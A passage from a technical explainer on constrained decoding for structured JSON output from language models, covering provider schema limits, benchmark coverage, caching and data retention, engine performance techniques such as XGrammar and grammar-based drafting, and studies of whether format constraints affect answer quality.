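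This substitute works less well on Anthropic's service. A field that accepts text or `null` has two types, and Anthropic allows only 16 such fields because, it says, they "create exponential compilation cost". A schema with 20 of them would fit OpenAI's rules but exceed Anthropic's limit. Making those fields optional instead would bring the schema within Anthropic's published limits, but OpenAI rejects optional fields, so a developer who uses both services may need two versions of one schema.

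### How many real schemas the engines accept

How much these restrictions matter depends on the schemas people use. *JSONSchemaBench* contains 9,558 schemas. Most come from public code on GitHub, and others describe function calls, server software configuration and content at *The Washington Post*. Geng and colleagues used it to test guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines, XGrammar (an open-source engine built for fast decoding), OpenAI's service and Gemini.

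Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine processes without an error, and empirical coverage is the share for which the model's output then matches the schema. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it shows how far a developer can trust an engine once it has accepted a schema. The open-source engines ran with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which produced one answer per schema. A schema counted as a failure if compilation or generation took more than 40 seconds.

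In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of schemas accepted and the second is the percentage matched. The easy GitHub schemas have 10 to 30 fields and the hard ones 100 to 500.

| Engine | Function calls | Easy GitHub schemas | Hard GitHub schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 / 90 | 100 / 65 | 100 / 13 |
| guidance | 98 / 96 | 90 / 86 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 85 / 75 | 61 / 39 |
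| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 91 / 79 | 69 / 28 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 86 / 59 | 47 / 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 30 / 29 | 9 / 9 |
| Gemini | 86 / 86 | 8 / 7 | under 1 |

OpenAI and Google accepted far fewer of the GitHub schemas than the open-source engines did. When OpenAI accepted a schema, the output almost always matched it. Geng and colleagues interpret this as a conservative strategy of supporting only what a provider can enforce reliably. Both services did much better on function calls, which are closer to what their customers use them for.

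The matched percentages are not a fair comparison of open and hosted engines, because the hosted services used larger models. The accepted percentages depend much less on the model, but they probably understate what developers could do, since a developer can often rewrite a rejected schema, for example by making its optional fields mandatory. The hosted figures also date from before OpenAI extended its subset and before Anthropic had a comparable feature.

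Guidance ranked first on most measures, and Geng and colleagues released the benchmark through the guidance project. Several of them work at Microsoft, where guidance began. The schemas are public, so others can repeat the test, and an independent run with current versions would be stronger evidence for the ranking.

An engine can accept a schema and still enforce it incorrectly. Geng and colleagues also ran the open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid examples. These tests can show whether an engine is over-constrained, meaning it blocks some valid output, or under-constrained, meaning it lets some invalid output through. After removing tests that did not apply, they had 43 categories, each covering one feature. XGrammar failed to compile a schema in 3 categories and let invalid output through in 38. Guidance failed to compile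 a schema in 25 and let invalid output through in 1. A developer may not notice for a long time that an engine skips a rule, because the model may follow the rule unaided.

More recent evidence shows how much rejections can reduce the number of valid answers. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested two models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from 35 PDF documents using five schemas, first with the schema in the prompt and then with each provider's structured output. The number of valid answers fell from 107 to 77 out of 210 with structured output, though a guarantee should have raised it.

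The résumé schema accounts for most of that fall. With the schema in the prompt, 26 of 42 answers were valid. In structured mode, all three providers rejected it, although it has only 31 fields, so there were no valid answers. On the other four schemas, the total number of valid answers barely changed, from 81 to 77, but some models improved and others got worse. The two Claude models produced valid answers only for sports results. GPT-5.2's share of correct fields on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%, counting every field in an invalid answer as wrong.

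The largest schema in the test, which describes company financial reports, has 369 fields, far below the 5,000 properties that OpenAI's guide allows. No model produced a valid answer for it in either mode, so a schema's field count is a poor guide to whether it will work.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Besides refusals, another exception to the guarantee is truncation at the token limit, which leaves the JSON unfinished even when the service has accepted the schema. The risk grows with the length of the answer. In the test by Ferguson and colleagues, the schema had only 16 fields, but the correct output for a research paper averaged about 25,000 tokens because of long reference lists. They suggest that constraints can make this problem worse, because the grammar prevents a model that is running out of space from skipping mandatory fields and closing the object early. Anthropic advises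 developers to retry with a higher limit.

A complete answer can also contain wrong values. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to fit the schema, even when the input is unrelated to it. If a developer's schema requires a name and an email address and the user pastes in a recipe, the model may invent both. OpenAI recommends telling the model in the prompt what to return in such cases, such as empty values. The schema must permit those values, or the mask will block them.

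*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models produce acceptable JSON and how often the values in it are correct. Each of 21 models received a schema in its prompt. Every model produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In a further test of three of the models, the provider enforced the schema on 115 items taken from audio. The share of correct values changed little, by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

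Some JSON was still unacceptable with enforcement. The share of acceptable JSON rose by almost ten points for two Gemini models, to 95.6% and 86.9%, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4, a difference of about seven answers out of 115. The published figures do not separate failures caused by rejected schemas from those caused by truncated answers or other problems.

Correctness is also harder to score than validity. In the prompt-only test by Ferguson and colleagues, 90% of the answers on sports results were valid, but only 12.5% of the fields were scored as correct. The scoring treated a whole list as one field, so a list of athletes could fail because of its structure even when most of the individual values were right. The 87.5% failure rate therefore overstates how often the models misread the documents.

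Anthropic's service also does not guarantee the capitalisation of enum values. If a schema permits `"Conversation topic 3"`, the output may contain `"Conversation Topic 3"`, with no error and no unusual stop reason. The change typically affects the first letter of a word after a space. A program that sorts records by exact category name would fail to match the altered value. An exact mask would have ruled out the capital T, so the decoder apparently enforces a looser rule on capitalisation than the schema does. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing enum values, and avoiding values that differ only in case.

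### Cached schemas and private data

Compiling a schema takes time, and most developers reuse the same one, so providers keep the compiled version. At launch, OpenAI said that a typical schema took under 10 seconds to process on the first request and a complex one up to a minute, with no added delay after that. Its current guide limits the first-request delay to fine-tuned models in one passage but applies it to any new schema in another.

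Anthropic keeps compiled grammars for 24 hours after their last use. Changing the schema's structure forces a new compilation, as does changing the set of tools in a request that uses both features. Editing only a description does not, presumably because descriptions do not affect which strings are valid.

Caching compiled schemas conflicts with zero data retention, which matters to some customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines this as not keeping prompts or responses after the company has processed a request. A cached schema is useful only if it outlasts the request, so OpenAI's launch announcement excluded schemas from zero retention.

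Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists structured outputs as eligible for zero retention with a qualification, because the company stores no prompts or answers but does cache the schema. Anthropic also warns in its privacy guidance that using the feature may override zero-retention controls for schema information. The 24-hour cache period runs from the last use, so a schema that a customer sends every day could stay in the cache indefinitely. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and their later versions, and does not offer zero retention on them without express authorisation.

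Some customers have OpenAI store their content in a chosen region, such as Europe. OpenAI may still store their schemas outside that region because it classes schemas as system data, along with billing information and usage statistics.

For most schemas this is harmless, because a field name such as `email` reveals nothing about anyone. The risk comes from schemas that developers build for a single person or document. In the 2023 experiments on matching words to catalogue entries, accuracy was highest when the grammar listed only the candidates for the word being matched. A hospital might similarly give the model an enum of one patient's medicines so that it cannot name any others, which would put the patient's prescriptions in the schema.

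Anthropic allows customers who have signed the necessary agreement to process health information under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, but it forbids putting that information in schemas, including in field names, enum values, fixed values and text patterns. It caches schemas separately from messages and does not give them the same protection. A developer can still restrict the model to certain medicines, for example, by listing them in the prompt under neutral codes, such as `M1` and `M2`, and writing a schema that accepts only the codes.

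## Making constrained decoding fast enough for shared servers, from 2024

Many early tools served one person running one model. A hosted service handles many customers' requests on the same processors, often with a different schema for each, so slow grammar work for one customer can delay the others. Engines released since 2024 have cut the time for a typical JSON mask to tens of microseconds, mainly by separating the work they can do before decoding from the work they must do during it.

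### Two separate costs

Constrained decoding can delay an answer in two ways. The software compiles each new schema once, which postpones the first token, and it computes a mask at every step, which can slow all the tokens that follow.

The first user to send a schema has to wait for it to compile. NVIDIA's guide to NIM, its packaged software for serving models, recommends using JSON schemas with XGrammar, the fastest engine NIM offers. When XGrammar does not support a constraint, NIM may fall back to Outlines, which can slow the system, particularly on the first request.

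The cost of the masks grows with the vocabulary and with the number of simultaneous requests. A mask needs one bit per token, so for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens it takes up

128,000 / 8 = 16,000 bytes

Servers process requests in batches and produce one token for every request in the batch at each step. With 256 requests, the masks for a single step add up to

256 × 16,000 = 4,096,000 bytes

or about 4.1 MB. Copying that much data to a GPU is quick. Over a connection that carries 25 billion bytes a second, it takes about 0.16 milliseconds. Filling in the masks is harder, because they contain nearly 33 million yes-or-no answers and the requests are usually at different points in different schemas. Red Hat (2025) describes a state tracker inside vLLM that follows each output and updates the valid tokens as it grows. If the server samples for the whole batch at once, one late mask holds up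 every request in it, including requests for plain text.

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* lists even larger vocabularies, with 151,000 tokens for the Qwen models and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3. It also notes that the overhead is most noticeable with small models, because their own computation takes so little time.

### Checking most tokens in advance

A grammar with unlimited nesting allows infinitely many stacks, so an engine cannot store a mask for each one. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found in *XGrammar* that most tokens can be checked without the full stack. XGrammar checks those tokens during compilation and tests only the rest while the model generates text.

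The engine first turns the grammar into a pushdown automaton that reads bytes. Each rule becomes its own automaton, and the stack records which rules are unfinished. The top of the stack gives the position within the current rule.

Suppose the model is partway through a JSON string. Wherever that string appears, the token `cat` is valid because it continues the string, and a token that begins with a raw line break is invalid because JSON does not allow one inside a string. But the token `"]` closes the string and then a list, so it is valid only if the string is an item in a list. The engine has to look further down the stack to check this.

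For each position in the automaton, XGrammar sorts the vocabulary into tokens that are always valid, tokens that are always invalid, and tokens whose validity depends on the rest of the stack. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary and a general JSON grammar, only 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens fall into the last group.

XGrammar then reduces this group by working out what can follow each rule. The token `"cat` would close the string and continue with letters. JSON never allows letters directly after a string, so the engine can reject the token without checking the stack. This leaves 120 tokens to test during decoding. If each of 256 requests had 120 tokens to test, the server would make about 31,000 tests per step instead of nearly 33 million.

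Storing the sorted vocabulary for every position would take 160 MB for the JSON grammar. Inside a string, almost every token is valid, so XGrammar stores only the exceptions. Where very few tokens are valid, it stores only those. This reduces the total to 0.46 MB.

During decoding, XGrammar looks up the stored lists for the current position and tests the remaining tokens against the full stack. When a grammar allows several readings of the same text, XGrammar follows a stack for each reading and allows any token that is valid under at least one of them. It keeps these stacks in a tree with shared branches, so it can avoid copying them and quickly return to an earlier state.

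The last step is to overlap the remaining work with the model's computation. The next mask and the next logits both depend only on the tokens already chosen, so the CPU can compute the mask while the GPU computes the logits. The two are needed together only at sampling. Compilation can similarly run while the model processes the prompt.

Dong and colleagues timed the engine as they added each improvement, using the general JSON grammar and Llama 3.1 8B. Each row includes the improvements in the rows above it.

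| Version of the engine | Time per mask |
|---|---|
| Plain pushdown automaton, testing the whole vocabulary | 65.8 ms |
| Redundant states merged | 38.3 ms |
| Token lists prepared in advance | 0.154 ms |
| Small rules folded into larger ones | 0.035 ms |
| Check on what can follow each rule | 0.018 ms |

The prepared lists account for most of the gain. In a separate test on an H100, a data-centre GPU, the model took about 6 milliseconds per token. A mask that takes 65.8 milliseconds to compute would therefore make up most of the total time, while one that takes 0.018 milliseconds is finished well before the logits are ready.

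The paper's main claim is a speedup of up to 100 times for general grammars. Dong and colleagues measured it against Outlines, llama.cpp and lm-format-enforcer on a desktop computer with an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X processor and an RTX 4090 GPU. For JSON schemas, which are more common on hosted services, XGrammar was up to 3 times as fast as the best alternative.

Dong and colleagues tested complete servers with an H100 GPU and an AMD EPYC 7R13 processor. In the serving program SGLang, replacing Outlines with XGrammar cut the time per token from 44.2 to 6.8 milliseconds for Llama 3.1 8B. In another program, MLC-LLM, turning XGrammar on raised the time per token from 9.0 to 9.2 milliseconds with 16 simultaneous requests following JSON schemas. This supports their claim of almost no overhead, but only for batches of up to 16 requests, which are small for a busy service.

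Llguidance, the engine behind the guidance library, does little preparation and computes most of each mask during decoding. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same opening characters share a branch. If the parser rejects `re`, the engine can skip `read`, `ready` and `reader` together. Because decoding can start almost immediately, llguidance suits schemas that a service uses only once. XGrammar's preparation is more useful when many requests share a schema. The XGrammar tests did not include llguidance, so they do not show which is faster on a given workload.

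### Tools that change with every request

Preparing a grammar in advance helps less when the grammar keeps changing, which is common with agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes requests that offer dozens or even hundreds of tools, often with access controls that give each user a different selection.

A company with only 20 tools has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible selections of them. If an engine caches a grammar for each complete selection, the same selection will rarely recur, so most requests have to wait for a new compilation. Because every selection draws on the same 20 tool schemas, XGrammar-2 caches the parts of a grammar separately and reuses them in new combinations.

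The engine recognises a part it has seen before by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the part's structure. Two tools that both take a date could therefore share everything the engine has prepared for dates. A part's hash also depends on the hashes of any parts it refers to, so the engine starts with the simplest parts and works upwards. Parts that refer to each other in a loop have no simplest member, so the engine gives them provisional hashes and refines these using the structure of the loop.

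Two schemas may share a part but differ in the text that follows it. For example, a text field may have a comma after it in one schema and a closing brace in the other. Tokens that stay inside the field are unaffected, so XGrammar-2 keeps the results for those tokens and rechecks only the ones whose validity may depend on what follows.

XGrammar-2 also delays much of the preparation until it is needed. If a request offers 200 tools and the model calls one, preparing masks for the other 199 is wasted. The engine prepares a fixed number of the slowest masks while the model processes the prompt, and prepares each of the others when decoding first reaches it. Preparing a mask during decoding adds no delay only if it takes less time than the model's next step, so the engine tries to prepare the slowest ones early.

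Agents also switch between prose and fixed formats within one answer. For example, a model may write a sentence to the user, then a tag that names a weather tool, then the JSON arguments for that tool. An ordinary grammar can describe this, but the rules become cumbersome because they must allow any prose that does not contain a tag. XGrammar-2 adds a rule called TagDispatch, which pairs each tag with a grammar. The engine leaves the prose unconstrained while it scans for all the tags at once. When a tag appears, the engine applies the matching grammar until the arguments are complete, then resumes scanning.

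With ambiguous grammars, the number of pushdown states can grow exponentially. To avoid this, XGrammar-2 uses an Earley parser, which keeps a set of partly matched rules for each position in the text. The engine stores token lists only for rules whose next element is a literal character, because only those can immediately accept or reject a token.

Li and colleagues report that XGrammar-2 compiles tool grammars more than six times as fast as earlier engines and adds almost no delay in complete servers. They have added it to SGLang and vLLM. Independent measurements on real agent traffic would be useful because the team includes some of XGrammar's developers and the cache's benefit depends on how much the tools in different requests have in common.

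### Reading the stack once

XGrammar still has to test some tokens against the stack at every step. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* describes a way to eliminate those tests. The method relies on the paper's proof that, for any given token, a finite automaton can read the parser's stack and determine whether the token is valid.

In the earlier example of nested lists of numbers, `]` is valid after a number if at least one list is open, and `]]` is valid if at least two are. The stack can be any height, but for these two tokens it only matters whether one list is open or more than one, so a stack with 50 open lists needs the same mask as a stack with two.

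The method builds such an automaton for every token in the vocabulary and combines them into one that sorts all possible stacks into a finite number of classes, each with a precomputed mask. During decoding, the engine reads the stack once to find its class and looks up the mask, so the time this takes no longer depends on the size of the vocabulary.

SynCode, an earlier engine, also avoided parsing during decoding. Unlike the newer method, which is exact, it considered only the first two grammar symbols that each token covers, so it let some invalid tokens through.

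Compared with the best existing method, it computed masks up to 700 times faster for complex programming-language grammars and up to 30 times faster for JSON schemas. The speedup is smaller in a complete server because the model still has to compute its logits. Overall output speed came close to that of unconstrained decoding, and the advantage was largest for small models and large batches.

Preparation is quick for simple grammars but can take significant time for complex ones. If it took 60 seconds and saved one millisecond per token, for example, it would pay for itself after

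60 / 0.001 = 60,000 tokens

A model's developer could prepare the masks for Java once and share them with everyone who uses the model, as the paper recommends. Masks for a customer's schema that appears in only one request can't be reused this way.

### Drafting several tokens at once

Many servers use speculative decoding to produce more than one token per pass through a large model. A drafter, such as a smaller model, proposes the next few tokens. The large model then scores all the proposed tokens in one pass, accepts those before the first one it rejects, and adds one token of its own. When the server is handling few requests at once, this pass takes little longer than an ordinary step, because much of the time is spent reading the model's weights from memory.

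Each position in the draft needs its own mask, which depends on the draft tokens before it. The engine has to advance the parser through text that the large model may reject, compute masks along the way, and then return the parser to the last accepted token. With seven draft tokens per request there are eight positions, so the 4.1 MB of masks for a batch of 256 becomes about 33 MB. The drafter usually doesn't take the grammar into account, so it may propose a field name or a line break that the schema forbids. The server then discards that token and everything drafted after it.

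Zhang and Arora (2026), in *Grammar-as-a-Drafter*, use the grammar to generate part of the draft, since it determines much of the text in a JSON record. For example, after the model writes `"John Smith"`, a schema with a fixed field order and fixed spacing may allow only `, "email": "` before the next value.

Before each pass, their software compares the drafter's proposal with the grammar. It keeps tokens that match the text the grammar requires and, where the grammar allows a choice, any valid token. At the first conflict, it discards the rest of the proposal. It then fills the remaining space with required tokens until the grammar next allows a choice or the draft is full.

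The large model checks the drafter's free choices as usual, but the server accepts the required tokens automatically. The model still has to process the required tokens because later tokens depend on them, but it can skip computing their logits.

Earlier systems also took advantage of required text. SGLang inserts it in a separate step called jump-forward decoding, and llguidance returns it to the server as "fast-forward tokens". Putting required text into the draft avoids the separate step and keeps any useful proposals from the drafter.

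Zhang and Arora of Google tested the method in vLLM on four of the company's TPU v7x chips. The model wrote character profiles as JSON objects with eleven fixed field names, always choosing the most probable token. The drafters were MTP, which uses an extra prediction component attached to the model; DFlash, a small separate model; and an n-gram drafter, which copies continuations from earlier text. The baseline for each was its fastest setup without help from the grammar.

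| Drafter and model | Tokens per pass, alone | Tokens per pass, with grammar | Speedup, 1 request | Speedup, 64 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTP, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2.06 | 5.43 | 2.68× | 1.14× |
| MTP, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.99 | 5.31 | 2.81× | 1.21× |
| DFlash, Qwen3-4B | 1.57 | 4.13 | 2.66× | 1.27× |
| N-gram, Qwen3-4B | 1.30 | 3.64 | 2.75× | 1.70× |

The gain shrinks on a busy server even though the grammar contributes as many tokens as before. Zhang and Arora break each speedup into three factors: the number of tokens in the output, the number of tokens per pass, and the time per pass. For the smallest model, the first two stay at 1.38 and 2.64. The third falls from 0.73 with one request to 0.31 with 64, because the passes take longer relative to the baseline. Rounded, the products are

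1.38 × 2.64 × 0.73 ≈ 2.7

1.38 × 2.64 × 0.31 ≈ 1.1

Some of the extra time comes from scoring longer drafts. The chips sit idle for the rest, because the software needs the tokens the model has just accepted before it can plan the next draft. A second implementation in the Rust programming language has less of this delay and was still 1.22 times as fast as its baseline with 128 simultaneous requests.

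Speeding up constrained decoding can slow down other customers' requests. When a quarter to a half of the requests in vLLM used a schema, those requests finished 2.2 to 3.2 times sooner, but plain-text requests in the same batches took 7% to 42% longer per token. The whole workload still finished slightly sooner, though a provider that mainly sells chat might not want that tradeoff.

The method can also change the content of an answer. A grammar fixes the required text but not how it is split into tokens. Zhang and Arora's software always inserts the standard split, while a model constrained by a mask may generate a different one. In one case, Qwen3.5-0.8B gave a single space a logit only 0.25 higher than that of a three-space token, then continued with smaller tokens for the rest of the answer. Inserting the standard tokens avoids this, which accounts for the factor of 1.38 above, but it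 also changes the context for every token the model generates afterward.

In the vLLM tests, none of the 64 outputs in any configuration matched the baseline token for token, though all of them matched the required format. The two versions agreed on 85% to 96% of values chosen from a fixed list, but on only 47% to 69% of numbers. The model did not consistently assign a higher probability to either version, and the new one was more probable for 31 of 64 requests in each of two tests. The model can invent many of the values in a profile, so values copied from a document would probably change less often. Zhang and Arora did not measure accuracy on a copying task, and a provider would need to do so before assuming the change affects only speed.

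### When customers write the grammar

On a hosted service, customers usually supply the schemas, so they determine how much work the compiler does. Providers can meter prompts by the token, but even a short schema can use processor time and memory that other customers' requests need. This can happen when a customer is simply describing a complicated form.

Even ordinary schemas can overload a slow engine. In server tests by Dong and colleagues, outputs averaged 53 tokens, but some calls with 32 simultaneous requests exceeded a 600-second time limit.

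The cache that avoids repeated compilation grows with every new schema, so without a limit it would eventually fill the memory or disk if new schemas kept arriving. XGrammar-2 limits the cache's size and removes the least recently used entries when it reaches that limit. Li and colleagues say this rarely happens, because the entries are compact.

Engines can also limit the growth of a single grammar. XGrammar folds small rules into larger ones to save time during decoding, but it caps the size of both the folded rule and the result to keep the automaton from growing too large. XGrammar-2 uses a compressed representation for repeated elements, which would otherwise need many separate states.

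An operator still needs limits outside the engine, such as a maximum compilation time, which Anthropic sets at 180 seconds. Compiling schemas in a separate process with its own memory limit also helps, because a failure then ends one request and leaves the server running. However, tighter limits also reject more of the complicated schemas that real applications need.

### Validity under load

Speed tests usually measure tokens per second, but developers also need to know whether answers stay valid when a service is busy. The cloud provider DigitalOcean tested this in 2026 and published results that reflected badly on its own product. Manikandan Kurup described the tests in a tutorial for the company, and *DigitalOcean measured structured output under load, and its own managed endpoint slipped* (2026), an article on the API directory APIs.io, summarises them.

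Kurup used four kinds of schema: a simple classification, a nested tool call, a decision with many fixed options, and the extraction of a list of objects. He first tested them on a single H100 with vLLM and XGrammar, increasing the load from 1 to 400 simultaneous requests. Heavy load delayed responses, but every response that came back matched its schema, even with 270 requests waiting in the queue.

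He then ran the same tests on DigitalOcean's managed service, where the share of valid responses fell from 100% to about 85% under load. The invalid responses had been truncated, which a mask cannot prevent. DigitalOcean does not disclose which engine and version the service uses or how it groups requests, so the cause of the truncation can't be determined from these tests.

The self-hosted server also had faults. XGrammar silently ignored three constraints that another engine enforced, all in parts of a schema with no declared type. In another case, an answer had every required field in the right type but gave an invoice total of 38.58 for items that added up to 34.65.

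Truncation also makes automatic retries risky. If 15% of attempts fail independently and the developer's code keeps retrying, the average number of attempts per answer is

1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18

The service then receives 18% more requests when it is already under strain, which may truncate more answers. Kurup recommends checking first whether the answer finished, then whether it parses, whether it matches the schema, and whether its values make sense. The right response depends on which check fails, because repeating a prompt with the same token limit tends to truncate the answer again.

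## The dispute over whether constraints lower answer quality, from 2024

Engines can now enforce a schema with little delay, but researchers and toolmakers disagree about whether this makes answers worse. Many of their comparisons change several things at once. A developer who turns on structured output often rewrites the prompt too, and the result also depends on the schema's design and the model's training with schemas. The effect of masking tokens is the easiest to isolate because it can be calculated arithmetically.

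### How a mask changes the odds

A mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not how likely that is. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of what it would write after A is valid, compared with 90% after B. Without a mask, the probabilities of a valid answer with each start are

A: 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009

B: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090

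Valid answers make up 9.9% of the model's output, and about 9% of those start with A. A mask allows both A and the other token, because each can lead to a valid answer, and leaves their odds at 90 to 10. Sampling therefore picks A nine times in ten, and greedy decoding picks it every time. After A, the decoder has to continue with text that the model rarely produces.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, define the correct distribution as the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs and rescaled to add up to one. To sample from it one token at a time, a decoder would use

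*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) *c*(*t*) / Σᵤ *p*(*u*) *c*(*u*)

where *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, and *c*(*t*) is the probability that the model would finish with a valid output if it wrote freely after that token. Ordinary masking uses 1 in place of *c*(*t*) whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely that ending is.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect by asking Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1. It succeeded about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that accepts only `00000` and five-digit strings starting with 1, and the success rate fell to 30%. The model chose 0 as the first digit about half the time, after which the grammar allowed only zeros. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the same grammar with a model that gives all 17 valid strings equal probability. `00000` should appear in one of every 17 outputs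 on average, but masking produces it half the time.

The distortion disappears if every allowed token is equally likely to lead to a valid output. In the first example, suppose a clearer prompt raised the valid share after A from 1% to 95%. The correct probability of A would then be

0.855 / (0.855 + 0.090) ≈ 0.90

which is what the mask already gives. Training on schemas can have the same effect. Masking is therefore most likely to distort the output of a model that would rarely follow the format unaided, and a prompt that never describes the format makes this more likely.

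### Correcting the odds

The simplest exact correction is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and the software discards invalid answers. In the example, this would take about ten attempts per valid answer. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the number of attempts has no guaranteed limit, so the method can become impractical for a strict format.

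Park and colleagues propose a method named ASAp, which starts as ordinary masking and improves its estimates of *c* after each output. Suppose the decoder has written one answer starting with A, and all the invalid continuations fail at the very next token. ASAp then lowers its estimate for A from 1 to 0.01. On the next attempt, the probability of A falls from 90% to

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) ≈ 8%

It settles at 9% once the decoder has also tried B. With a real grammar, invalid continuations fail at many different points, so the estimates take much longer to improve.

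To test ASAp, Park and colleagues generated 2,000 outputs for each of 36 problems with Mistral-7B. Thirty of the problems involved writing short programs. On one of these, ASAp produced 1,588 correct outputs, compared with 12 for ordinary masking. On another, it produced 69, compared with 363. Park and colleagues report no strong effect on the number of problems solved, and on some problems ASAp's estimates had barely improved after 2,000 outputs. ASAp's first output is the same as ordinary masking would give, so the method does not help a service that generates only one output per request.

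*The Parser Already Knows* proposes a lighter correction. *GrammarRL* trains the model on its grammar, which avoids repeated sampling but requires access to the model's weights.

### *Let Me Speak Freely?* and the reply

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether format constraints lower answer quality by comparing plain-language answers with formatted ones on three reasoning tasks. GSM8K contains school maths problems, Last Letter involves joining the last letters of several names, and Shuffled Objects involves tracking items as they change places. They also tested four classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. The main models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

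On the reasoning tasks, scores generally fell as the format became stricter, and JSON mode usually scored lowest. On classification, JSON mode often matched or beat plain-language answers, perhaps because it allowed fewer possible answers.

Some of the losses had causes other than masking. On Last Letter, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning. JSON mode does not fix the order of fields, and a mask that required the reasoning first would have prevented this. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON and 23.4% when it also specified the fields. Tam and colleagues attribute such drops to restrictive schemas. But they also report parsing errors in 60% of Haiku's JSON answers on that task, so much of the drop may come from malformed JSON, which a mask prevents.

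They tested only GPT-4o mini with an enforced schema. Its score fell from 94.6% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 82.9% to 81.8% on Shuffled Objects, but rose from 83.1% to 86.1% on Last Letter. Rewording the plain-language prompt changed scores more, with a standard deviation of about 4 to 6 points.

The company .txt, which makes Outlines, published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt found that a JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. He wrote new prompts that described the format and included an example, then repeated the three reasoning tasks on the same model. Accuracy with and without the format enforced was 78% and 77% on GSM8K, 77% and 73% on Last Letter, and 44% and 41% on Shuffled Objects. The Last Letter difference is six questions out of 150.

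Kurt also criticised the use of Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answers. For one set of recorded plain-language responses, a strict text pattern gave a score of 35%, Haiku gave 57%, and a more flexible pattern gave 61%. The extraction method therefore changed the score far more than the mask did in his own tests.

In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) reproduced Kurt's result on Llama 3 8B but got a different result on GPT-4o mini. The table gives GPT-4o mini's accuracy in percent, with zero or three worked examples in the prompt.

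| Task | Examples | Plain language | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 94.3 | 93.5 |
| GSM8K | 3 | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| Last Letter | 0 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Last Letter | 3 | 92.0 | 93.3 |
| Shuffled Objects | 0 | 95.1 | 89.8 |
| Shuffled Objects | 3 | 92.7 | 65.9 |

Castillo could not close the gap on Shuffled Objects by rewriting the prompts. With three examples, JSON mode scored 62.6% and function calling, which uses a schema mask, scored 69.5%. JSON mode does not enforce a schema and did no better, so the JSON format or the examples are more likely than the mask to have caused most of the drop.

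### Separating the format from the mask

Kurt's Last Letter tests separate the effects of the prompt and the mask. Without a mask, changing from a plain-language prompt to a JSON prompt raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. Adding a mask to the JSON prompt raised accuracy to 77%. The new prompt contributed more than the mask, although both gains are small for a test of this size.

These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later compared plain text with JSON, XML and YAML on eight reasoning tasks. The researchers gave GPT-4o equivalent instructions for each format and varied the wording of the system prompt. They found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

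The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two levels of statistical significance. At the stricter level, only two combinations showed an effect. JSON lowered accuracy on Shuffled Objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised it on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 tests. The method could also miss real effects, since a change from 25% to 33% on a test of computer operations did not count as an effect.

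Yuan and colleagues also found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Their main experiments requested the format in the prompt and did not use a mask, so the results are better evidence about whether JSON harms reasoning than about whether masking does. In the Structured Output Benchmark, enforcing the schema changed the share of correct values only slightly.

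### Room to reason

A schema can lower accuracy by leaving no room for intermediate steps. For example, if a model is asked whether a network contains a route between two points and the schema allows only yes or no, it has to answer in a single token, after one pass through a fixed number of layers.

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that a model restricted to a finite set of permitted answers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that certain fixed-depth circuits can compute. Most complexity theorists believe that finding routes in networks of any size lies outside this class. A model that can write intermediate steps can solve this problem by following the route one point at a time.

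The proof concerns inputs of unlimited size, so it does not predict accuracy on a small network. An unmasked model that answered immediately would face the same limit. The loss therefore comes from the missing steps, and a grammar that permits them avoids it.

CRANE, the decoding method that Banerjee and colleagues propose, applies the mask only to the answer. The model is prompted to put its formulas between the markers `<<` and `>>`. It writes freely until it produces `<<`, and the grammar then constrains its output until `>>`. The constraint can turn on and off several times in one response.

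They tested the method on maths problems whose answers are formulas. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas for four of the nine models.

| Model | No reasoning, no mask | No reasoning, mask | Reasoning, no mask | Reasoning with CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
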